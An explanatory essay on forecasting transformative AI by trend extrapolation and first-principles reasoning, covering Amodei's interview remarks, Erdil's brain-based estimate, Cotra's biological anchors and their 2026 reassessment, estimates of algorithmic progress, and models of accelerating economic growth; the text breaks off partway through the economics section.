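# Forecasting transformative AI from trend lines and first principles, and why the forecasts sound strange

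## What the method is and what its users claim for it

Trend extrapolation means fitting a simple curve to past data and extending it to predict future values. Since the 1980s a small number of researchers, and lately the heads of some AI companies, have combined it with reasoning from basic facts about computers and brains to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Many of their estimates put it within a few years or decades, and they describe a world in which machines do nearly all intellectual work, which other people find too odd to take seriously. The disagreement is partly about the data and partly about whether seeming odd is evidence against a forecast.

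Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, summarized the method in February 2026, in an interview in Bangalore with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath for his series *People by WTF*. Kamath asked what Amodei knew that he and his audience did not. According to a third-party transcript (The Singju Post, 2026), Amodei answered that he knew very little that they didn't, and that most of his worldview follows from what anyone can see. But for ten years he had watched people dismiss possibilities with the thought "Oh, that can't happen. It would be too weird", and assume that somebody else was dealing with the matter. Meanwhile, "just extrapolating the simple curve", or trying to reason out what comes next, had kept leading to "counterintuitive conclusions that almost no one believes". He said it was almost as if one could "predict the future for free".

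He added that a forecaster needs some empirical knowledge and some intuition, because "you can't reason from pure logic", and he considered trying to do so a mistake of its own. In another interview from the same month, Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei caricatured people who start from the idea of self-improving AI, draw an exponential, and conclude that humanity will have Dyson spheres (hypothetical structures that enclose a star to capture its energy) nanoseconds later. He countered that large companies take months longer than individual programmers to adopt a tool that is easy to install, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it first. So Amodei also rejects some conclusions as absurd, but he bases the rejection on something he has observed.

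The statement is thin evidence that the method works. "Over and over again" claims a track record, but in that answer Amodei listed no strange extrapolations that came true and none that failed. He does describe one case elsewhere in both interviews. In 2019, at OpenAI, he saw the performance of GPT-2, an early language model, and concluded that models would keep improving as they received more data and computation. Many people inside and outside the company did not believe this. He told Patel that he had put the chance at about 50%, far above what he thought others would give it. That was a good forecast, but a more modest achievement than easy knowledge of the future.

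Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject. Kamath told him that Anthropic was worth $380 billion or $400 billion on revenue of about $15 billion. Fortune (2026) had reported a month earlier that the company, like most that only build models, was making heavy losses, and that it had told investors it was on track to break even by the end of 2028. Investors who pay such a price presumably expect far more capable products. Amodei replied that warning about risks is not a marketing strategy, and that the regulation Anthropic supports holds the company back. This is a better defense of his warnings about danger than of his forecasts of speed, since a belief that powerful AI is close can help a company raise money whether or not the AI is dangerous. Quartz wrote that his long essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, "also reads as a positioning statement". *Artificial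 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, describes a wider circularity. The firms that invest most in AI often have the most aggressive timelines, so their forecasts and their spending reinforce each other and neither independently confirms the other. None of this refutes Amodei's argument, and if its premises are as public as he says, outsiders can test them without trusting him.

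The approach is much older than Anthropic. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power and the falling price of computation to estimate when machines would match it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues published scaling laws for language models, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. These gave forecasters a curve for AI itself as well as for hardware. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) extrapolated the growth of computation and efficiency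 to 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues turned similar trends into a dated scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, began to plot the length of the tasks those systems can complete.

### What the forecasters are trying to date

Forecasters use several thresholds for transformative AI, and the choice of threshold can change the forecast date by decades. Sarma and colleagues collect the common ones.

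- Transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it by a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modellers often substitute something they can measure, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the version in OpenAI's charter, means systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The charter leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most".
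- High-level machine intelligence is the usual term in surveys of experts. Its wording is unstable: Sarma and colleagues themselves give it once as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, and once as machines that outperform humans at every task, which is a far harder test.
- Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including the task of learning new skills.
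- "Powerful AI" is Amodei's own threshold, which he also calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains it as machines with the ability of Nobel laureates in many fields, able to build things autonomously. Amodei told Kamath that it is purely virtual and does not include robots.

Transformative AI is the only term on this list defined by its effect on the world rather than by what a system can do. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it; people build it into widely used products; and its effects begin to show in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Forecasts also depend on wording, even within one survey.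 In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the "full automation of labor".

### Four steps

Whatever its threshold, a forecast of this kind has four parts, though its author may not set them out separately.

1. Choose a quantity, such as the computation that goes into training the largest models, or a score on a test.
2. Fit its growth: find the simple curve that runs closest to the past values.
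3. Extend the curve to a later date.
4. Say what the value at that date would mean in the world.

In his January 2026 essay, as Axios quotes it, Amodei writes that if "the exponential" continues, which he says is not certain but has a decade-long track record behind it, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. In that one sentence he fits a trend, extends it and says what the result would mean, but he does not name the quantity that is growing. When Patel asked him about the exponential a few weeks later, he described models that had advanced from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student and on towards PhD-level and professional work. This ranking has no units, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from it. To test the forecast, a reader has to replace the ranking with a measurable quantity, and different choices can give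 different dates.

### Doubling times and logarithmic axes

Most of the curves in this field are exponential, meaning the quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Forecasters usually state the pace as a doubling time. If a quantity starts at Q and doubles every D months, its value after t months is Q × 2^(t/D).

In an invented example, a quantity is 5 today. One analyst thinks it doubles every 7 months, and another thinks it doubles every 4. Two people can get estimates this far apart by fitting different years of the same noisy data.

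| Months from now | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 | 16 | 40 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 54 | 320 | 5.9 |
| 36 | 177 | 2,560 | 14 |

Over two years, the slower pace gives about 3.4 doublings and the faster pace gives 6, so a modest disagreement about the rate leads to a sixfold difference in the result. The gap keeps growing over longer periods.

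Forecasts of a date are less sensitive to error. Suppose something important happens when the quantity reaches 5,000, a thousandfold rise that takes about ten doublings. The slower curve gets there in 70 months and the faster in 40. If the true threshold is 50,000, reaching it takes another 3.3 doublings, which delays the date by 23 months on the slower curve and 13 on the faster. A large part of the method's appeal is that a forecaster can be wrong by a factor of ten about the level that matters and still come within two years of the right date, as long as growth doesn't slow.

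Forecasters call a factor of ten an order of magnitude. They usually draw their charts on a logarithmic axis, where each order of magnitude takes up the same height, so 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. On an ordinary axis, exponential growth looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis it is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A doubling time of 7 months gives a slope of about half an order of magnitude a year, and a doubling time of 4 months gives about nine-tenths. A straight line is easy to extend, and departures from it are easy to spot. But a logarithmic axis also makes big errors look small. After two years the two analysts' forecasts differ sixfold, as the table shows, yet their lines are less than one order of magnitude apart on the chart.

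Forecasters most often extend the trend in computation, which they count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computation used to train the leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Researchers also find better methods, which reach the same result with fewer operations. Forecasters call this algorithmic progress, and they multiply it by computation to get effective compute. Suppose that developers use four times as much computation each year, and that each year's methods need only a third as much as the previous year's for the same performance. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year and doubles in a little under three and a half months, compared with 6 months for computation alone.

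Analysts cannot measure effective compute directly. It combines growth in physical computing power and improvement in algorithms into a single straight line, and the algorithmic trend is much harder to observe. Analysts infer that trend by estimating how much computation an older method would have needed to match a newer one, and companies do not publish all of their methods.

### From a level on the curve to an event in the world

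First-principles reasoning, which derives a forecast from basic facts and constraints instead of from past progress, can be used at any of the four steps. Sometimes it limits how far a trend can be extended. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, from about $100 million in 2023 to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025, but that this obviously could not continue because "the GDP is only so large". Four more years at that rate would bring revenue to around $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy. This one fact from outside the revenue data is enough to show that growth must slow, but not when it will.

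Usually, however, forecasters rely on reasoning at the last step, to interpret what the values on a curve mean. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, Amodei describes the scaling laws as predicting an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities as computing power grows, and says that another year or two of them would probably bring powerful AI. That description already interprets the data, because the 2020 laws concern prediction error, which in Sarma and colleagues' summary improves by the same fraction with each doubling of an input. The laws don't establish how much less error a model needs before it can do a scientist's job, and Sarma and colleagues call the relation between such measurable quantities and general intelligence "unclear".

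The essay then argues without the trend line. If AI can do most cognitive tasks far better than people, Amodei writes, "it stands to reason" that very rapid economic growth could follow, through faster science, better technology and more efficient operations. From the same premise, he expects AI to disrupt employment more than earlier technologies did, and perhaps for longer. He used a phrase close to "it stands to reason" when he described to Kamath how one predicts the future. These predictions rest on a general picture of what intelligence does in an economy, not directly on any data series about AI, and Amodei hedges them with "could" and "may".

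Amodei also reminded Kamath of an opposing principle, Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. It says that when some parts of a process speed up, the remaining parts come to limit the whole. If AI made four-fifths of the work in a project instantaneous and left the last fifth alone, the project would go only five times faster. Both principles are sound. Which one dominates depends on how much of the world's work resembles that last fifth, an empirical question that can't be settled from a capability curve.

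The gap is clearest when the quantity is computation. A trend line in FLOP doesn't show where human-level ability begins, so the forecaster has to take that threshold from elsewhere. Since Moravec, the most popular choice has been the human brain. Sarma and colleagues point out that the models built on this comparison assume, without demonstrating, that a computer with the brain's computing power would amount to AGI.

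## Dating advanced AI from the computing power of the brain

Forecasters take the threshold from the human brain because it is an existing system that can do science, write software and run companies. It does this with a finite amount of processing, a finite lifetime of experience and a design compact enough to fit in a genome. If thinking is a physical process of this kind, a machine with similar resources and a good enough learning algorithm could do the same work. The brain's example shows that some amount of computation is enough, but not how to use it. Engineers might need far less computation than the brain uses if their methods are better than evolution's, or far more if they are worse.

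As Erdil recounts in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ray Kurzweil made a famous prediction in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2029. He based it on an estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10^16 operations per second, and on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves his date by less than seven years. The date depends much more on whether anybody will have found a suitable algorithm by the time the hardware is ready, which the calculation leaves out.

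### Erdil's search for the missing algorithm

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI development, thinks forecasters should reason this way more often. He thinks trend extrapolation often predicts the pace of progress more reliably on tasks that AI already does to some minimal standard. But first principles, in his view, work much better for tasks that AI cannot do at all or does very badly, because the data contain no useful trend. He wrote in 2025 that if researchers had good tests of remote work or robotics, AI systems would score very poorly on them, and a straight line through the scores might put success decades or centuries away.

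His evidence is a series of forecasts based on what AI could do at the time. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers that reaching it would take a century or more. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do. It omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that stood out nine years later.

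These cases are good evidence that people who extrapolate from current abilities miss new ones. They are weaker evidence for reasoning from the brain, since Erdil names nobody who did so in 2016 and foresaw the abilities missing from Ng's table. One of his examples even counts against reasoning from first principles. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne argued from principle that what computers can do ultimately depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. The principle was wrong, because deep-learning systems now do many things for which nobody wrote the rules.

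Erdil's own forecast starts from four conditions that, he argues, are together sufficient to build a neural network capable of any cognitive task a human brain can perform.

1. The network runs at 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly what researchers estimate the brain does.
2. Its training uses 10^24 FLOP, because a person lives for about a billion (10^9) seconds by the age of 30.
3. Its training algorithm takes up much less than 100 megabytes, and an evolution-like search could discover it with much less than 10^45 FLOP. The size limit comes from the genome. The search limit comes from thermodynamics, which restricts how much useful computation evolution could have done.
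4. It gets as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning.

Erdil writes that by 2025 developers could meet the requirements for running speed, training computation and data for most tasks. The largest models had passed 10^24 FLOP of training computation about two years earlier. Since AI still fell short of people in many areas, he concludes that its algorithms were inferior to the brain's. He treats finding a better algorithm as a search that requires an unknown amount of effort.

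Erdil supposes that the computation needed to develop human-level AI is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the total the world has already used on AI, probably 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP, and the 10^45 ceiling. Starting from 10^30, 15 orders of magnitude remain. He expects the cumulative total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which would cover three of the 15, or 20%. (Starting from 10^26, it would cover three of 19, or 16%.) He halves the 20% in case the model is wrong and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation and can spread the cost of training across all the copies of a model.

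The 10% depends on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, which reflects ignorance and isn't based on measurement. Someone who expects researchers to search far more cleverly than evolution did would put most of the probability near the bottom of the range and get a much higher figure. Someone who thinks AI laboratories aren't running a search like evolution's would see no reason to count their computation as progress through it. The brain can supply a target but not a date, so the forecast also relies on the thousandfold growth, which is itself extrapolated from a trend.

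### Cotra's biological anchors

The most detailed attempt to combine the two came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. In 2020 it asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Her 169-page draft is usually called Bio Anchors. Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the draft was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had concentrated on the structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux".

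Cotra asked when an AI project might be able to afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model whose many copies would together amount to transformative AI. As a visual summary by Epoch AI shows, she divided the problem into how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods and when somebody could pay for it.

She based her estimate of the requirement on the computation that "trained" the human brain. That phrase could mean several things, and she gave each meaning a probability distribution and a weight.

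| Anchor | What it takes as a guide | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's processing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A network with the brain's processing power and feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with the brain's processing power and as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same kind of network as the short-horizon one, with feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
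| Long-horizon network | The same, with feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the processing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime and evolution figures are direct estimates of computation. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one did as much processing as a nematode, a tiny worm. For a human lifetime, Epoch AI's summary gives an unadjusted estimate of about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times Erdil's figure for much the same quantity. Cotra thought this was still too low, because machines are generally less efficient than their natural counterparts and because a requirement that low would have made it quite likely that AlphaStar, a system that played the video game *StarCraft II*, had used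 enough computation to transform the world. She raised the median to 10^28 and gave the lifetime anchor little weight.

The network anchors rely on the brain's speed instead of its history. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would do about as much processing as a brain for each "subjective second", the time the model takes to handle as much data as a person handles in one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words. She estimated the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a network) from existing networks with that processing power, and used scaling laws to estimate how many examples a network of that size needs. The total training computation then depends on the length of each example, which she called the effective horizon length and defined as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model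 predicting the next word gets feedback at once, but a plan for a company may take years to prove good or bad. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

For the affordability half she projected three trends.

- Algorithms: efficiency doubles every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- Hardware: the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
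- Spending: the largest training runs grow quickly until 2025, after which their cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra took that ceiling from earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

For any year, the three trends give the size of the largest training run someone could afford, measured by the standards of 2020 algorithms. The probability of transformative AI by that year is the share of the requirement distribution below that size. This was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for very early years, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for later years, because over several decades researchers would probably find routes other than scaling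 up 2020 methods.

In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson revised the approach in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He kept effective compute as the central quantity but modelled spending, hardware research and software research as parts of an economy in which partly capable AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He defined AGI as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* that Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. The revision moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

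### What the forecast got wrong

Six years after the report, Alexander revisited it in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He judged a median in the 2050s no longer plausible, since most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Because transformative AI has not arrived, Cotra's forecast can be compared only with later forecasts, and nobody can yet say how far off its date was. Someone who expects AI to change the economy slowly could still defend 2050 for an event on the scale of the industrial revolution. The growth rates, however, can be checked against data.

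Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. He takes the second figure from Epoch AI's data, in which physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. Physical computation alone therefore grew as fast as the two had expected effective compute to grow, even though their forecast included better algorithms. They came close on spending and hardware prices but left out the lengthening of training runs. Their large error was on algorithms, which they assumed would improve by about 30% a year, while the measured improvement was about 200%.

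Alexander puts the gap in training compute between the AI of 2020 and AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so on this estimate AGI would take about 10^35, which is close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. The number of years needed to close the gap equals its size in orders of magnitude divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

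- At 3.6 times a year, effective compute gains 0.56 orders of magnitude annually, and 12 ÷ 0.56 is about 22 years.
- At 10.7 times a year it gains 1.03, and 12 ÷ 1.03 is about 12 years.

Counting from 2020, the dates are 2042 and 2032. The first is earlier than Cotra's median because her rate changes over time. Her trends for the years after 2025 multiply to a factor of only about 2.5 a year, and at that pace twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years.

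By the same arithmetic, correcting only the algorithmic rate, from 1.3 to 3.0, reduces the 22 years to 13, while correcting only the growth of physical computation reduces them to 18. Alexander is therefore right that one parameter, the algorithmic rate, caused most of the error. But he goes too far when he says that the choice between short and long horizons hardly matters at this scale. The medians of those anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, which is nine years at the rate Cotra and Davidson expected, nearly as much as the whole effect of getting the rate wrong.

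Cotra acknowledged this weakness in a passage that Alexander quotes, saying she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 study in which Hernandez and Brown trained six image-recognition models, published between 2012 and 2019, until each matched the performance of AlexNet, a well-known 2012 model. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than that, reasoning that large groups of researchers could optimize directly for a simple, well-defined test but not for a transformative model that did not yet exist.

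The caution explains only part of the miss. A halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, still far below 3.0. Matching AlexNet was also an easy task by then, and Alexander writes that later research found measured progress differs about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious gains, and hard ones.

John Crox had already updated Davidson's model in 2025, using Epoch AI's growth rates, and got a date of about 2030. Alexander treats this as a sign that the model's structure was sound and only its inputs were wrong. But Crox also assumed a much lower requirement for full automation than Davidson had, because he judged that the AI of 2024 could already do a small share of AI research. The faster growth rates therefore account for only part of the change.

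### Do the anchors do any work?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had rejected the method altogether. He thought the brain's computation did not usefully constrain when AI would arrive, because a machine would not work the way the brain does. As Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky expected a new kind of technique whose advantage could not be measured as a percentage gain in the efficiency of the old kind. Similarly, nobody could build an airplane in 1900, but people could by 1920. If existing techniques would take until the 2050s to succeed, he argued, somebody would probably find better ones sooner.

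Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date. Charles Platt had observed that people always seem to predict advanced AI about thirty years ahead, and a report from 2020 had now settled on 2050. *Bio Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 post, has a mock dialogue in which Yudkowsky forecasts that, two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI thirty years away. Cotra did address this concern in the report, where she tried to show that her method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years as well. If so, the date doesn't slip as time passes, but the anchors could still be irrelevant, since a method can give the same wrong answer every year.

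Alexander answered in 2026 that the anchors had held up better than Yudkowsky expected. AI had improved mainly through more computation, the scaling laws had mostly held, and no new paradigm had overturned them. The stranger anchors, the highest and lowest, cancel out, so a forecaster who keeps only the middle one gets nearly the same date. He gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting AI before 2050, though the speedup came from existing methods.

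Critics replied the same year that Cotra's procedure can't be defended by saying its errors cancel out. Averaging reduces random error when each estimate follows the truth, but it doesn't help when the procedure produces irrelevant estimates. If Cotra's procedure led her to give a tenth of the weight to a calculation about nematodes, they argued, readers should doubt its other results too. They also thought Alexander had missed a change of the kind Yudkowsky predicted. Since 2024, developers have improved "reasoning" models by letting them compute for longer before they answer, but Cotra counted only the computation used in training.

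Alexander mentions this change but considers it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. It may be larger than he thinks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale and found that the leading models improved almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as before. The speedup began some months before reasoning models became common, so they can't fully explain it.

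The complaint about nematodes is weaker against Holden Karnofsky's reading of the report. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky concedes that the method has little history behind it, unlike climate modelling, but calls it the best available source of a best guess. He then argues that the details matter less than the limits, because AI training will probably reach some of the report's more extreme milestones this century, and those strongly suggest that transformative AI is feasible. For this argument, the evolution anchor can be unrealistic as long as it represents more computation than transformative AI would need.

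Even a generous upper limit on the computing power required is useful only if someone can eventually afford that much. The evolution anchor is 18 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, and in Cotra's model cheaper hardware accounts for at most six of those. The blogger nostalgebraist had raised the general problem earlier, describing the report as an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law continues. If computing power grows for long enough, it will pass any threshold, however absurd. He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers.

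Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that Cotra's model was useful given hers. He also expects AGI before Moore's law breaks down. But he conceded the broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, and said that the number nostalgebraist had mentioned in passing turned out to be "where all the action was".

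The forecast changes a lot when other people supply these numbers. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier contests) predicted hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their median answers into Cotra's model, kept her distribution for the amount of computation required, and got about 2090, forty years later than her own inputs had given. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* attributes much of that gap to different views on how fast the price of computation would halve, so nostalgebraist had reason to worry about hardware too.

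*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* observes that Cotra spent most of her time on the computing requirement, whose distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on the growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, noticed that her final distribution was too narrow because she gave the halving time of prices and the pace of algorithmic progress single values instead of ranges. It put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as the current median. Proper ranges would have allowed for more very early dates and more very late ones, so they would have given little comfort to anyone who took the model's uncertainty as a reason not to worry.

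A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a less innocent explanation in the comments, though one involving ordinary motivated reasoning rather than deceit. Social pressure may have more or less decided Cotra's conclusion in advance, and with a higher rate of algorithmic progress she would have adjusted something else until the date again sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that her source for the rate was the only systematic study then available, which left her little room to choose. The reader pointed out that in 2022, when Cotra moved her median estimate earlier, to about 2040, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a faster algorithmic rate. This shows that she could have adjusted other inputs to reach a more respectable date, but not that she did, and the reader admitted that the theory is hard to disprove.

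### How fast do algorithms improve?

The post-mortem treats a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms as the true figure, but researchers still disagree widely about it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho collected published estimates for the main stage of language-model training. Including their margins of error, they range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold, though he acknowledges that this guess could easily change.

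The range is wide because researchers have to infer algorithmic progress indirectly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho wrote with colleagues in 2025, is a clear example. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as

C = k × log F + b,

where log is the natural logarithm, k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation the models differ in size but share a training recipe, so b stays fixed. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

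The factor is very sensitive to k, because k is in the exponent. The first two LLaMA generations give rates of 5 and 4 times a year, and the third gives 20. With statistical error included, Ho and colleagues get a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Other estimates vary just as widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, quotes an Epoch AI figure equal to about 2.8 times a year, a 2025 guess by Amodei of about 4, and a figure of about 3 for models that anyone can download. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60. To measure how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls, it draws a line through the models that used the least computation to reach each level. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result is driven by a few wasteful models, including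 Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used so much computation that almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. The objection is a good reason not to use the high figures for progress at the frontier, which is what matters for dating transformative AI.

We can illustrate how the disagreement affects a forecast with the earlier gap of twelve orders of magnitude, assuming physical computation grows by a factor of 3.6 each year.

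| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Growth of effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra's assumption) | 4.7 times | 18 |
| 2 times | 7.2 times | 14 |
| 3 times | 10.8 times | 12 |
| 10 times | 36 times | 8 |
| 50 times | 180 times | 5 |

Ho's 80% range for algorithmic progress, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, implies a wait of 5 to 14 years. Counting from 2020, the fiftyfold rate would have produced transformative AI by 2025, which did not happen. If algorithms really had improved that fast, either the gap was wider than twelve orders of magnitude or gains on tests don't fully carry over to the work that would transform an economy. Cotra assumed slower progress because of the second possibility. Ho takes it seriously too, since developers can tune models to do well on tests, but he thinks it should lower the estimates only a little.

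It is also unclear what these figures measure. Ho points out that if efficiency improved tenfold each year, it should have risen a millionfold in the almost six years between the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs are not that different. He attributes much of the gain to better training data, including text written by larger models.

Experiments support another explanation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from a published estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the period's main innovations one at a time from small models to measure how much each had contributed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other studies that the rest added less than another tenfold.

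They found that much of the difference comes from innovations that help more in larger training runs. At 10^15 FLOP, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM, an older type of network. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 26 times less. If this trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain exceeds a factor of 20,000. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the last five orders of magnitude are extrapolation, and Epoch AI warns against relying too heavily on one paper.

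The forecasts from Cotra onwards multiply growth in computation by growth in algorithmic efficiency as if each would continue without the other. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that a few old innovations become more valuable as training runs get bigger, part of the measured algorithmic progress depends on spending on computation. A better estimate of the algorithmic rate would not fix this problem, because the rate itself would fall when that spending slows. The remaining orders of magnitude of effective compute would then take longer to cross than the table suggests.

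## Economic models in which growth speeds up

Cotra extended past growth rates into the future. Economists who study long-run growth ask what determines those rates. In several of their standard models, the growth rate keeps rising once AI can do human work, until output heads towards infinity within decades. Most people take such a result as proof that the model is wrong, and instead expect the steady growth they are used to.

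Karnofsky points out in *This Can't Go On* that steady growth also has strange consequences if it lasts. He assumes growth of 2% a year, about the pace of the richest economies, which doubles an economy every 35 years. After 8,200 years the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. He also cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

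Karnofsky's follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, responds to readers who objected that people can create more value without using more material. They are right, since economic output measures value, not weight. But for growth to continue this way, better ideas would have to make a single atom worth more than everything the world now produces.

Karnofsky sees three alternatives: growth fades out, it explodes, or a catastrophe ends it. An explosion would also be short, because an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within 20.

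The argument rules out thousands of years of steady growth, but it doesn't establish when growth will change. It is consistent with a slowdown spread over the next two millennia, with nothing unusual happening in a reader's lifetime. Karnofsky takes an explosion seriously because growth has sped up enormously since 5000 BC, and the few percent a year that we think of as normal is only a couple of centuries old.

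### Two ways to extend the long record

Robin Hanson, in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), divides human history into periods of steady exponential growth, separated by sudden jumps in the growth rate. Farming made the economy grow about 250 times faster than it had under hunting and gathering. Industry made it grow about 60 times faster than it had under farming, and it now doubles roughly every 15 years. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson has only two jumps to generalize from, though, and the pattern alone doesn't show what would cause a third.

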